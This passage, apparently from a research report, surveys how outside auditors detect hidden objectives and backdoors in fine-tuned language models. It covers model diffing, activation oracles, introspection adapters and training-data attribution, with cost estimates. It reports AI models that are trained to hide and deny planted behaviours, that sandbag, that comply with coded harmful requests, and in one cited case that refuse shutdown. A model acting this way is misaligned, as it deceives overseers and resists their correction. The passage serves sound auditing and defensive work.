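However, TRACE scored 0.232 when the auditor had prepared for the wrong fault. That is well below chance, so TRACE usually rated the backdoored models as safer than the clean ones. Bao and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, on models with up to 32 billion parameters, so TRACE's accuracy on models trained by reinforcement learning is unknown.

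Four to eight references of each kind were enough, which meant 12 to 24 training runs in total. Each run used 64 short examples and one GPU. By the same arithmetic as before, 24 runs would cost about $4 for an 8-billion-parameter model and $36 for a 70-billion-parameter one. A small group could build a set of references for a popular base model and then check every new fine-tune of it at almost no extra cost.

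### Finding a base to trust

All these methods need the base model's weights. Outsiders are best placed to audit the fine-tuned models that individuals and small companies upload. In July 2025, Zhong and Raghunathan counted more than 3,000 versions of Llama 2 7B on Hugging Face and more than 1,000 of Qwen 2.5 7B. If an uploader doesn't say which model they started from, the auditor can subtract each plausible candidate's weights from the uploaded model's. Fine-tuned weights usually stay close to their starting point, so the correct candidate should give by far the smallest difference.

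A developer's own flagship is harder to audit this way. Google published both the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, but other developers release only the finished model. An auditor could compare Kimi K3.1 Pro with K3, from which Moonshot AI made it, but this would show only what changed between the two. Applying SVD to the finished weights, without subtracting those of an earlier version, is an unreliable substitute. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried it, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

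The base model may itself be untrustworthy, and comparing a later version with it won't reveal behaviour that both share. For example, if a company's pretrained model already favours one country's government, comparing it with the chat version would reveal the politeness and refusals that chat tuning added, but not the bias.

Sometimes the base model also has part of what produces a behaviour but doesn't normally show it. Kassem and colleagues steered the original models with directions they had found by comparing models, and several gave the same false or harmful answers as their fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning seems to have activated these directions rather than created them. An auditor should therefore be careful about claiming that a developer put a behaviour into a model, even when the comparison is clear.

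One precaution is to compare the model with its pretrained version, which is less likely than its chat version to contain something the developer added late. The comparison then also includes all the changes from chat tuning, however. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports an encouraging test with five false facts planted in two chat models. The ADL agent did about as well when the base was the pretrained model instead of the chat model. But the false facts were the last thing these models had learned, and the researchers had trained them in heavily, so a subtler behaviour might well go undetected among the other changes.

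In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. An auditor can compare the student with the model it started from, but not with the teacher, which may have a different architecture. The DeepSeek reasoning model in the study by Hu and colleagues was distilled from a publicly available starting model. If the student started from random weights, there is no earlier version to compare it with. Reading the teacher's output is not a reliable alternative, even if the developer publishes it, because it may not reveal what the student learned. The cat-loving model, for example, learned its preference from lists of numbers.

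A merge combines the weights of several fine-tuned models, often by averaging them. If all of them come from the same base, subtracting the base's weights from the merge leaves a weighted sum of their changes. The strongest component of that sum could come from a harmless model, such as one fine-tuned for maths, and the failure on the auditing-game model suggests that keeping only that component would work badly. If the merge's creator has published which models were merged, the auditor can compare each one with the base separately. None of the experiments above included a merged model, so it's hard to say how well this works.

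Introspection adapters, which make a fine-tuned model describe its own training, also work only for versions of a known base.

### Using another developer's model instead

If there is no usable base model, the auditor might compare the suspect model with one from another company. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's is useless here, since the two models may divide text into different tokens and use vectors of different lengths. Even if the lengths match, the 500th number in one model's activation doesn't correspond to the 500th in the other's. A crosscoder can still work, because it learns separate directions for each model.

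Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a crosscoder on 100 million pairs of activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They reserved some features for each model and left the rest to be shared. One of Qwen's reserved features was for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square, but strengthening the feature made it write propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism.

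The researchers had suspected they would find political features. In a second comparison, they unexpectedly found that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model cited copyright in refusing to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

These findings come from released models in which nothing had been planted. Still, most of the features reserved for one model didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers used automatic descriptions to pick out the worrying features, then tested those by steering. They recommend the method as an initial screen.

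The results also depend on chance. In three training runs that differed only in their random starting point, the main Communist Party feature appeared every time, while the American feature and the more specific Chinese features each appeared in two. An outsider should therefore plan for several runs. This kind of crosscoder is also not a good replacement for the ones above when a base model is available, because Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble getting it to separate a model from its fine-tuned version.

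Comparing only the models' outputs avoids the problem of matching their internals. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) finds this about as effective as an SAE-based comparison. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes another output-based method, which matched the SVD results on AuditBench and could use a model prompted to be safe in place of the missing base model.

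If the reference is another developer's model, the auditor also has to decide which of the two models is behaving oddly. A difference may come from the languages or customers each company serves, or from its refusal policies, rather than from anything hidden. If both models picked up the same fault, perhaps from the same web pages, the comparison won't show it.

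## Tools trained to put a model's internals into words

A sparse autoencoder or a crosscoder gives the auditor a ranked list of features, which someone must then interpret. Researchers have begun training language models to do this interpretation and report in ordinary sentences. Building such a tool requires many examples with known answers, but anyone can then try it on other fine-tuned versions of the same base model.

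### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its prompt and answers questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by training a LoRA adapter on a copy of the model whose activations it was to read. The auditor runs the suspect model on some text, records the activations at one layer, and writes the oracle a prompt such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Each of the first three question marks is a placeholder for one activation. After the oracle's second layer, the software adds the recorded activation $v_i$ to the oracle's own activation $h_i$ at that position:

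$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

Scaling $v_i$ to the same length as $h_i$ lets one oracle take activations from several layers, or the difference between two models' activations.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In some, an assistant had been given a system prompt, such as an instruction to talk like a pirate, and the oracle had to describe the assistant's tone from the activations. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to produce up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the passage whose activations were recorded, and any collection of text can supply unlimited examples of this kind. All the training activations came from the ordinary model, so the oracle had no training on activations from fine-tuned models before the tests.

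One test used 20 models that gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The researchers recorded activations while prompting each model for its secret, then asked the oracle a direct question. It named the word 21 percent of the time, against 4 percent for the best earlier white-box method. In another test, they fine-tuned models on the tastes of 100 invented people, ran them on only "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle about that person's tastes, such as their favourite food or sport. Oracles for the open-weight models were right about 14 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for an untrained copy. Since the prompt contained none of these tastes, the oracle must have recovered some of what fine-tuning had put in. But the fine-tuned models themselves answered over 80 percent of such questions correctly when asked outright, so asking the model directly works far better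 for knowledge it isn't hiding.

An oracle can also replace part of a model comparison. Karvonen and colleagues gave it the activation differences that the Activation Difference Lens uses and asked what was happening in the text. On models trained on a mix of bad advice and ordinary chat, an agent given the oracle's answers did about as well as one using the original method. Both typically identified the subject of the advice but not that the advice was bad. The oracle needed no tuning, while the original method needed about 100 trial runs to tune its steering strength.

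The main problem with oracles is that they answer whether or not the activations contain the answer. They are not trained to express doubt, and Karvonen and colleagues say they frequently guess wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could move the scores by 10 percent either way. One oracle, asked why a model had given a particular answer about electronic locks, invented a story about memorable brand names. The team's minimal training recipe probably made this worse. A question such as "Is the model hiding loyalty to Russia?" also gives the oracle material for a made-up answer. An auditor should ask the same question about the base model's activations on the same text, and distrust any answer the oracle gives for both.

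### Descriptions without a question

Natural language autoencoders avoid suggesting an answer because the auditor doesn't ask them anything. This is the tool that let Anthropic's agent find the root cause in the auditing game without any training data. It consists of two language models, both starting as copies of the target. The verbaliser turns an activation $h$ into a few short paragraphs, $z$. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error:

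$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad z \sim \mathrm{AV}(h)$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. If the text leaves out something important about the activation, the reconstructor can't put it back. Nothing in the formula requires readable text, however, and in some early runs the verbaliser's output turned to gibberish while the reconstructions kept improving. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, and then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that style.

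The descriptions often contain false details. For a passage on Korean history, the verbaliser's description might mention a chronicle that the passage never cites. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and that claims were more likely to be true if they appeared at several neighbouring tokens. Those checks cover only claims about the text, which anyone can look up, so they don't settle whether a claim about what the model "believes" is right.

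Still, the tool has helped diagnose a fault that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions showed the model treating one user as Russian before the prompt contained any plausible clue. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the reply. An outsider could have formed the same suspicion, but would have needed access to the training data to confirm it.

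It is less clear that an outsider could repeat the success in the auditing game. The researchers trained both halves of the tool starting from the suspect model, so the verbaliser may have drawn on knowledge of the planted documents in its own weights. They also read a layer just before the middle of the model. When they read one two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions named individual habits but not the reward-model idea behind them. The ready-made versions on Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) read layer 53 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B and layer 41 of the 62 in Gemma 3 27B, both about two-thirds of the way through. The best layer may differ between models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between fine-tuned versions, though they didn't study it carefully. An auditor could therefore try the public version first, but finding nothing with it would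 be only weak evidence that the model has nothing to hide.

Training a new verbaliser is expensive. The reinforcement-learning stage for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100s, or 576 GPU-hours, which would cost about $1,700 at the late-November price. If the cost grows in proportion to model size, Llama 3.3 70B would cost about $4,400, not counting the earlier training on summaries. Anyone who follows the auditing-game recipe exactly has to pay this again for every model they audit. Reading the output is slow. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens per activation, so a 200-token reply produces 100,000 tokens of description. In practice, the auditor will read the descriptions for a few chosen positions, such as the marker that opens the assistant's turn, or have another language model search the rest.

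The Jacobian lens, a relative of the logit lens, is a quick way to turn activations into words. It does this by estimating how small changes to an activation affect the later computation and averaging the estimates over many positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The improved version still needs only one matrix multiplication per layer, so it takes almost no compute to run. They released the code, ready-made lenses and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, but asked readers to treat the result as preliminary.

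Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted its own work in this direction. It used to aim mainly for a complete explanation of how a model's parts produce its behaviour. On 3 December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a focus on work that should help with safety within about 18 months. The complete explanation had proved difficult, while translating activations into text had worked well enough for Anthropic to build monitors on it, though not to make them the main defence. The team also changed focus because newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output may catch less. Outsiders can benefit when Anthropic publishes its methods, but they cannot use its monitors for Claude without Claude's activations.

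### Introspection adapters

Auditors can also ask a suspect fine-tuned model what it learned, after attaching a LoRA adapter called an introspection adapter. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues built theirs mainly for Llama 3.3 70B (*Introspection Adapters*, 2026).

They first trained known behaviours into models, mostly using example replies, much as AuditBench did with recorded conversations. Each behaviour, such as downplaying fire risks, had its own small adapter $\Delta_i$. The full collection had 682 models of eight kinds, including some with harmless quirks, secret triggers or deliberately bad answers to certain questions. The adapter behind most of the results used 598 of these models, from six of the kinds.

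Next, they wrote a first-person description $y$ of each behaviour and about 100 general questions $x$, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. They then trained a single adapter $A$ across all the models to give the right description for each one:

$$\mathcal{L}(A) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(i,x,y)}\left[\log p_{M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the base model and $\oplus$ means attaching an adapter. This training changes only $A$. The same $A$ has to work with hundreds of different $\Delta_i$, so it can't memorise one answer and will hopefully learn to reveal whatever the attached model has picked up.

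The adapter tended to hallucinate, so the researchers added a round of DPO, the same preference training that taught the open auditing-game model to exploit biases, using a tenth of the behaviours that they had held back for this. A language model scored the adapter's descriptions of these behaviours from 1 to 10 for accuracy, and each preferred description had to score at least 7 and beat the rejected one by at least two points. The researchers also paired true descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. An auditor then only has to attach $A$ to an unknown fine-tune of Llama and ask the questions.

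The adapter described the hidden behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56 AuditBench models, whose makers had trained them to deny it. "At least once" is a generous standard, because an outsider has no answer key to show which description is correct. When AuditBench's investigator agent used the adapter and made its usual ten guesses, it succeeded in 59 percent of runs.

With the adapter, the open copy of the auditing-game model revealed 16 of the 52 reward-model biases in its answers to 100 questions, compared with two without it. One of the 16 was a bias the model had never been trained to act on. However, the answers never mentioned that the model was trying to please a reward model. Each model used to train the adapter had one main behaviour to report, so the adapter was not trained to explain what dozens of habits have in common.

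Shenoy and colleagues also tested nine models that complied with harmful requests written in code but otherwise behaved normally. Another language model reduced the adapter's answers to five guesses, and at least one run identified the compliance for seven of the nine models. None of the guesses mentioned the code, so an auditor would know there was a problem but not how to trigger it.

The evidence on sandbagging is weaker. With an adapter attached, two of the models from the UK institute's game claimed some kind of deliberate underperformance in 33 percent of replies, against 16 percent for comparable models that didn't sandbag. The adapter got the details wrong, usually describing a password like the ones in its training set. The researchers had no benign Llama models for comparison and acknowledge that the adapter may have picked up on some unrelated similarity.

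Larger models gave better descriptions. In the Qwen3 family, accuracy on new behaviours of the kinds used in training rose from 37.7 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3 percent at 14 billion, while the same models without an adapter stayed below 10 percent. On AuditBench, adapters for the 14-billion-parameter model levelled off at about 10 percent, even when the researchers trained them on more kinds of behaviour. A hobbyist who picks a smaller model because it fits on one graphics card can therefore expect much worse results on unfamiliar behaviour.

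False positives are the biggest obstacle to using the method in public. The adapter tends to report some behaviours from the training set even when a model has none of them, and this is worst on the base model itself. One common false confession is that the model downplays medical emergencies. A civil-society group that published such a confession as a finding could wrongly accuse a developer of something serious. Here too, the group should make the comparison with the base model, and repeat it on several fine-tunes that it has good reason to think harmless.

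The adapter can sometimes reveal behaviour that was already in the base model, which subtracting the base would hide. Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as bases and trained new adapters on top of them without mentioning the hidden behaviour. The models' replies described it 8 and 10 percent of the time, compared with 22 and 26 percent when the behaviour came from later fine-tuning. These are only two cases, and base models also produce the most false reports.

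### Getting more from the same training models

Making hundreds of models is the laborious part, and an adapter soon memorises them. In November 2026, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found a way to create more without any further fine-tuning. They average the weights of two existing models:

$$\tilde\theta = \lambda\,\theta_i + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_j$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Models fine-tuned from the same base usually keep something of both behaviours when averaged this way, so a language model writes one description that combines the two. The team used the 520 Qwen3 14B models that Shenoy and colleagues had published. Without averaging, the adapter had nearly memorised them after 300 training steps, and its AuditBench results then got slightly worse. With averaged models making up three-quarters of the training examples, it kept improving and ended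 up 4.7 percentage points better.

The rate of correct descriptions rose from about 15 to about 20 percent, a relative gain of 31 percent. These figures are means over six training runs, so the gain is unlikely to be luck. But the gain was only 0.4 points on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the tougher training against confession. Averaging can't add a kind of behaviour that is missing from the original collection, and Boëlle and colleagues expect models trained by reinforcement learning to remain difficult. Averaging may help with merged models, since the adapter was trained on them, but the team didn't test this.

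Planted behaviours are also neater than the side effects of ordinary fine-tuning. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) ran 213 fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, and the base model of each, on 1,523 safety prompts. They then trained an adapter to report whether a model had become safer or riskier in each of 13 categories, such as violence or cybercrime. Their version processes the fine-tuning's contribution separately from the base model's, so the fine-tuning must itself be stored as an adapter. It worked to some extent on new models and new categories, and generally did better than the standard design. For a single suspect model, though, an auditor could run the 1,523 prompts, which takes little compute and gives direct evidence. The adapter makes more sense for screening many uploads.

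### One large bill and many small ones

Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge a "high upfront cost" but don't give a figure. Their descriptions of the training sets suggest about two million examples for the six kinds of behaviour, if the roleplay models had 2,000 each. At 500 tokens per example and two passes through the data, training would process two billion tokens. A 70-billion-parameter model would need $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ operations by the earlier formula for LoRA training, or 1,240 GPU-hours ($3,700) at the slow speed assumed for SAE training. Having language models write and check the examples might add $200 to $2,000. Training the final adapter costs little because the questions and descriptions are short. The total is around $4,000 to $6,000, excluding failed attempts and the weeks of work.

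In one experiment, training on 40 percent of the behaviours worked as well on AuditBench as training on all of them, which would cut the cost from $3,700 to about $1,500. For Qwen3 14B, an outsider can download the 520 training models and pay only for the last stage. That stage would take about six GPU-hours, or $17, even with 10,000 steps of 31 examples at 150 tokens each.

Using a finished adapter is even cheaper. On two H100s, Llama 3.3 70B can answer a batch of 100 short questions within about a minute. Renting both GPUs for an hour costs about $6, and the hour leaves time to repeat the questions on the base model. If a $5,000 adapter were used for a thousand audits, it would cost $5 per audit, less than the rental. Someone who wants to audit a single model and can't find an adapter for its base should start with the Activation Difference Lens.

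| Tool | Cost of building one for Llama 3.3 70B | Models with a public version |
|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | About $270 (90 GPU-hours) | Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Introspection adapter | About $4,000 to $6,000 | Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 up to 14B |
| Natural language autoencoder | About $4,400, plus the training on summaries | Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, Llama 3.3 70B |

The oracle's 90 hours were on H200s, which usually cost somewhat more than the H100 price used here. The list of autoencoders comes from a commenter on the Hacker News post *Natural Language Autoencoders*. Neuronpedia offers an API for the autoencoders it hosts and accepts new ones from outside researchers, so a university group could add a model that others want to audit. Yoshida and colleagues have also released their code and data.

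Llama 3.3 70B, the largest model in the table, dates from 2024. Anyone who wanted an adapter for a new flagship would have to train it from scratch. On the same assumptions, making the training models from Kimi K3 would take eight B300s about eight days and cost around $16,000. Few people can afford to fine-tune a model that size, so there would also be fewer uploads to audit with the adapter. Publishing an adapter also lets a dishonest developer test a model against it before releasing the model. Boëlle and colleagues suggest that an adapter's owner could keep it private and use it to certify models, but then outsiders would have to trust the owner.

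At least one organisation outside the big labs plans to build a more general tool. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, July 2026) describes how the research organisation Transluce hopes to train a model on a large collection of experiments on one subject model. The trained model would then answer questions such as whether the subject has an objective it wouldn't admit to, and produce data to test the answer. That might help with the false confessions, but it would again require a lot of training for each subject model.

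## Tracing a behaviour to training data the auditor may not have

An auditor who has found a hidden behaviour usually wants to know where it came from. Training-data attribution estimates which training examples caused a given output or behaviour, but the standard methods need the training data. Most developers of open-weight models keep that data private, so an outsider usually has to use substitutes.

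### Influence functions

You can measure a training example's effect directly by retraining the model without it and comparing the results, but doing this for every example would take too much compute. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*.

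Let $\theta$ be the model's weights and $\mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$ its loss on a training example $z$. Let $f(\theta)$ be whatever the auditor wants to explain, such as the log-probability of a suspicious reply. The influence of $z$ on $f$ is

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(z,\theta)$$

The gradient on the right, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on the example moves the weights. Multiplying it by the inverse Hessian $H^{-1}$ gives an estimate of how far the weights would move, and multiplying by the gradient on the left converts that movement into a change in $f$. If the score is positive, adding another copy of $z$ to a training set of $N$ examples would raise the log-probability by about $\mathcal{I}_f(z)/N$.

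The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the average training loss, which measure how sharply the loss curves around the current weights. One more example has little effect where the loss curves sharply, because moving the weights would worsen the model's predictions on the rest of the data, but it can move the weights a long way where the loss is nearly flat. With a single weight, the push from the example is divided by the curvature, so a push of 2 moves the weight by 0.5 if the curvature is 4 and by 20 if it is 0.1. The score would not account for this difference without the Hessian.

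For Llama 3.3 70B, the Hessian has about $5 \times 10^{21}$ entries and would fill ten billion terabytes, so researchers approximate it. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and estimates its curvature from two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. For a Llama matrix with 8,192 inputs and 28,672 outputs, these two matrices have about 900 million entries in total, compared with $5.5 \times 10^{16}$ for the exact block of the Hessian. EK-FAC then uses measured gradients to correct the estimated curvature along each direction. In the researchers' tests, it was about as accurate as an older method that often needs thousands of steps, each taking as much computation as a gradient.

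The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of a language model. Grosse and colleagues therefore add a damping term that keeps the matrix invertible. The score then estimates what would happen if the model learned the example while staying close to its present weights and outputs. They expect the score to miss larger reorganisations of the model during training, and a hidden objective might well involve one.

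One study scored training passages by their influence on a reply in which an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 passages shared words with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage came from a story in which a computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so an auditor shouldn't expect to trace a behaviour learned in pretraining to a single document. The scores also fell to nearly zero when related phrases appeared in the opposite order, which suggests that a relevant document could score low because of its wording.

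### Smaller gradients and the bill for computing them

Each example's gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights. At 16 bits, one gradient from Llama 3.3 70B takes 140 GB, so gradients for 6,000 training conversations would take 840 TB. *TRAK* (2023) describes a method that shrinks each gradient $g$ to a few thousand numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix, $\phi = P^{\top} g$. Random projections roughly preserve the dot products between gradients, which are what the scores depend on. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) gives the resulting formula as

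$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top} Q$$

Here $z$ is the output to be explained, $\Phi$ stacks the shrunken gradients of all the training examples, and $Q$ gives more weight to examples that the model predicts badly. The small matrix $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ replaces the Hessian. With 4,096 numbers per example, the 6,000 gradients fit in 49 MB. However, *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that if the projection shrinks the gradients too much, the scores may no longer separate influential examples from irrelevant ones.

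LoGra, from *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), avoids building the full gradient. A layer's gradient is a product of its inputs and the gradients at its outputs, so LoGra can shrink the two separately before multiplying them.

Projection saves storage, but the auditor still has to compute every gradient once. By the earlier formula, that takes $6 \times 70$ billion operations per token for Llama 3.3 70B. At the slow speed of 125 trillion operations a second, the cost depends almost entirely on which data the auditor wants to cover:

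- Six million fine-tuning tokens, or 6,000 conversations of 1,000 tokens each, take about 6 GPU-hours and cost $17.
- Fifteen trillion pretraining tokens, roughly what Meta used, take about 14 million GPU-hours and cost $41 million.

These figures cover only the gradients. Estimating the curvature takes at least one more pass over some of the data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes what is probably the largest search over pretraining data so far with published details. The search used the TrackStar method to score all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's pretraining text. On the same assumptions, the gradients alone for that search would cost about $50,000.

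### Libraries and how accurate they are

The most complete free library is probably Bergson, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested four methods on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They retrained the model 400 times on different subsets of the data and checked how well each method predicted the results. A score of 1 means the method ranked the outcomes perfectly, and 0 means its predictions had no relationship to the outcomes.

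| Method | What it uses besides the data | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | A complete training run, differentiated from end to end | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Several checkpoints saved during training | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final weights | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final weights, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

An outsider with a downloaded model can use only the two weakest methods on it directly. If the fine-tuning data is available, the auditor can repeat the fine-tuning from the base model and apply MAGIC to that run, although the result then applies to the copy rather than the downloaded model. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to find the tokens from which a 7-billion-parameter model had learned about biosecurity. Retraining without the top 10 percent of tokens raised the model's loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10 percent. They timed gradient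 collection only on models of up to 12 billion parameters, so an auditor with a 70-billion-parameter model should allow extra time for problems.

Even a weak method can help an auditor who wants a set of suspicious examples rather than an exact ranking. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 7- and 8-billion-parameter models on datasets in which half the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. This kind of training can make a model malicious on unrelated subjects. Removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the malice, and training only on the top 10 to 20 percent could make a model much more malicious than training on the full dataset. A real dataset may contain far fewer bad examples, which would make them harder to find.

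The paper's own method replaces $f$ with the model's activation along a chosen direction $v$, such as an SAE feature. This suits an auditor who has found a suspicious feature and wants to know which training data produced it. A much simpler version, the vector filter, runs the base model on each training example and measures how strongly the activations point along $v$. The filter took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples, while influence functions took 1,161 seconds, excluding the Hessian. At that rate, influence functions would take about two hours for 6,000 examples, or 19 hours on a model ten times the size.

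On a public set of conversations written by volunteers, the vector filter did best. A model trained on the 5 percent of the data that the filter ranked safest scored as well on following instructions as one trained on the full dataset, and its "evil" score fell from about 2.3 to 0.8 out of 100. But the filter sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were maths solutions with mistakes, which don't look evil. An auditor would do well to start with the filter, which takes less compute, and run influence functions if it finds nothing.

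Different methods also identify different examples as important. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could try several methods and report the one that supports the claim they want to make. An auditor who plans to accuse a developer should choose the method beforehand and, if possible, retrain a small model without the suspect examples.

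### Searching for matching text

Text search needs far less computing power than any of these methods and serves a different purpose. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI built for its OLMo models, finds passages in the training data that match parts of a model's reply word for word. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a version that covers 4.6 trillion tokens. It keeps the longest and most unusual matches, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the conversation. A search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical reply and needs no GPU, only an ordinary server with 64 virtual processors and 40 TB of fast disks.

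The search is fast because the software sorts every position in the corpus in advance by the text that follows it, like an alphabetical index of every phrase. It can then look up a phrase in a few steps instead of reading the whole corpus.

A match doesn't show that the document caused the reply, as Liu and colleagues themselves point out. The model may have learned the same phrase from many other places, or put it together from ordinary words. The search also misses causes that share no wording with the output, such as the lists of numbers that produced the cat-loving model. Small changes in wording can also break a match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming the variables in code snippets and searching for the originals. OLMoTrace did better than the paper's own tool on 7-token snippets, but far worse on snippets longer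 than 15 tokens, because every renamed variable broke up the match.

### Choosing public text that fits the weights

An auditor who lacks the training data could use a public corpus instead. The influence formula doesn't require the document $z$ to have been in the training set, so the auditor can score each public document by how much training on it would strengthen the behaviour. Computing gradients for a billion tokens with Llama 3.3 70B would cost about $2,800. The top-scoring documents might hint at the subject of the real data, but a high score is not evidence that the developer used them.

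Nobody seems to have tested this on a hidden objective. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) tests a related shortcut that uses a substitute for the model rather than for the data. The shortcut worked best when the substitute came from the same architecture family as the model, and this mattered more than the substitute's size. That helps someone who has the data but can't run the full model, which is the opposite of an outsider's usual problem.

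If the base model is public too, the auditor can look for text that would explain the change in weights. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, call their version SELECT. One training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so SELECT searches a pool of public text $D$ for a set of examples $B$ whose steps would add up to the observed change:

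$$\arg\max_{B \subseteq D} \sum_{x \in B} -\nabla \ell(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta_f - \theta_0)$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_f$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model supplies any missing labels. The software picks examples one at a time and takes the earlier picks into account, because simply choosing the best individual matches gives a lot of near-duplicates. It uses only the last layer's gradients, shrunk to 4,096 numbers.

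In the best-known test, Morris and colleagues targeted a small model fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. They picked 1,000 Wikipedia passages from a pool of 10,000 and trained a new model on them. It sorted 80 percent of articles correctly, compared with 66 percent for a model trained on randomly chosen passages and 88 percent for one trained on the real data. They also tested the method on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on web text. Training on the selected text reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the real data.

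However, the selected text was hardly any more similar to the real data than random text. On the Llama model, the measured distance fell only from 1.331 to 1.329. SELECT had found text that teaches a model roughly the same thing, which is more useful for copying a model than for investigating one. If a model had a hidden objective, SELECT might reveal that the fine-tuning data was about medicine, for example, but probably not that the examples discouraged people from seeing doctors. The researchers didn't test it on hidden behaviour. An auditor could add invented examples of several suspected behaviours to the pool and see which ones SELECT picks, though TRACE already does something similar with whole reference models.

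### Getting the model to recite its training data

Sampling from the model may recover actual training examples. Developers normally introduce the chat template only when they train a text predictor to act as an assistant. If the auditor prompts the model with only the markers that open a user's turn, the model generates the user's message, which is often close to an example from that stage of training.

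In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) drew a million samples this way from OLMo 2 13B, whose training data is public. They used a model that turns texts into vectors to compare each sample's meaning with that of the real training examples. Counting only near-exact matches in wording would have missed at least 90 percent of what they found. In one case, the model reproduced a maths question and its solution but changed some of the wrong multiple-choice options.

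The researchers then trained a smaller OLMo model on about 930,000 of these samples. On most benchmarks, it did about as well as a model trained on the real data, but it scored 0.50 on following instructions, compared with 0.66 for the other model. Another model recited questions from its reinforcement learning word for word, which surprised the researchers because that kind of training doesn't directly reward predicting the question.

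A million samples from Llama 3.3 70B would total roughly 900 million tokens and cost about $800. Ten thousand would cost $8, and reading them is an easy first step for a hobbyist. But some examples came out far more readily than others, and an auditor without the real dataset can't tell a recited example from an invented one. Auditors in the 2025 game used a similar method, which rarely revealed any of the planted biases.

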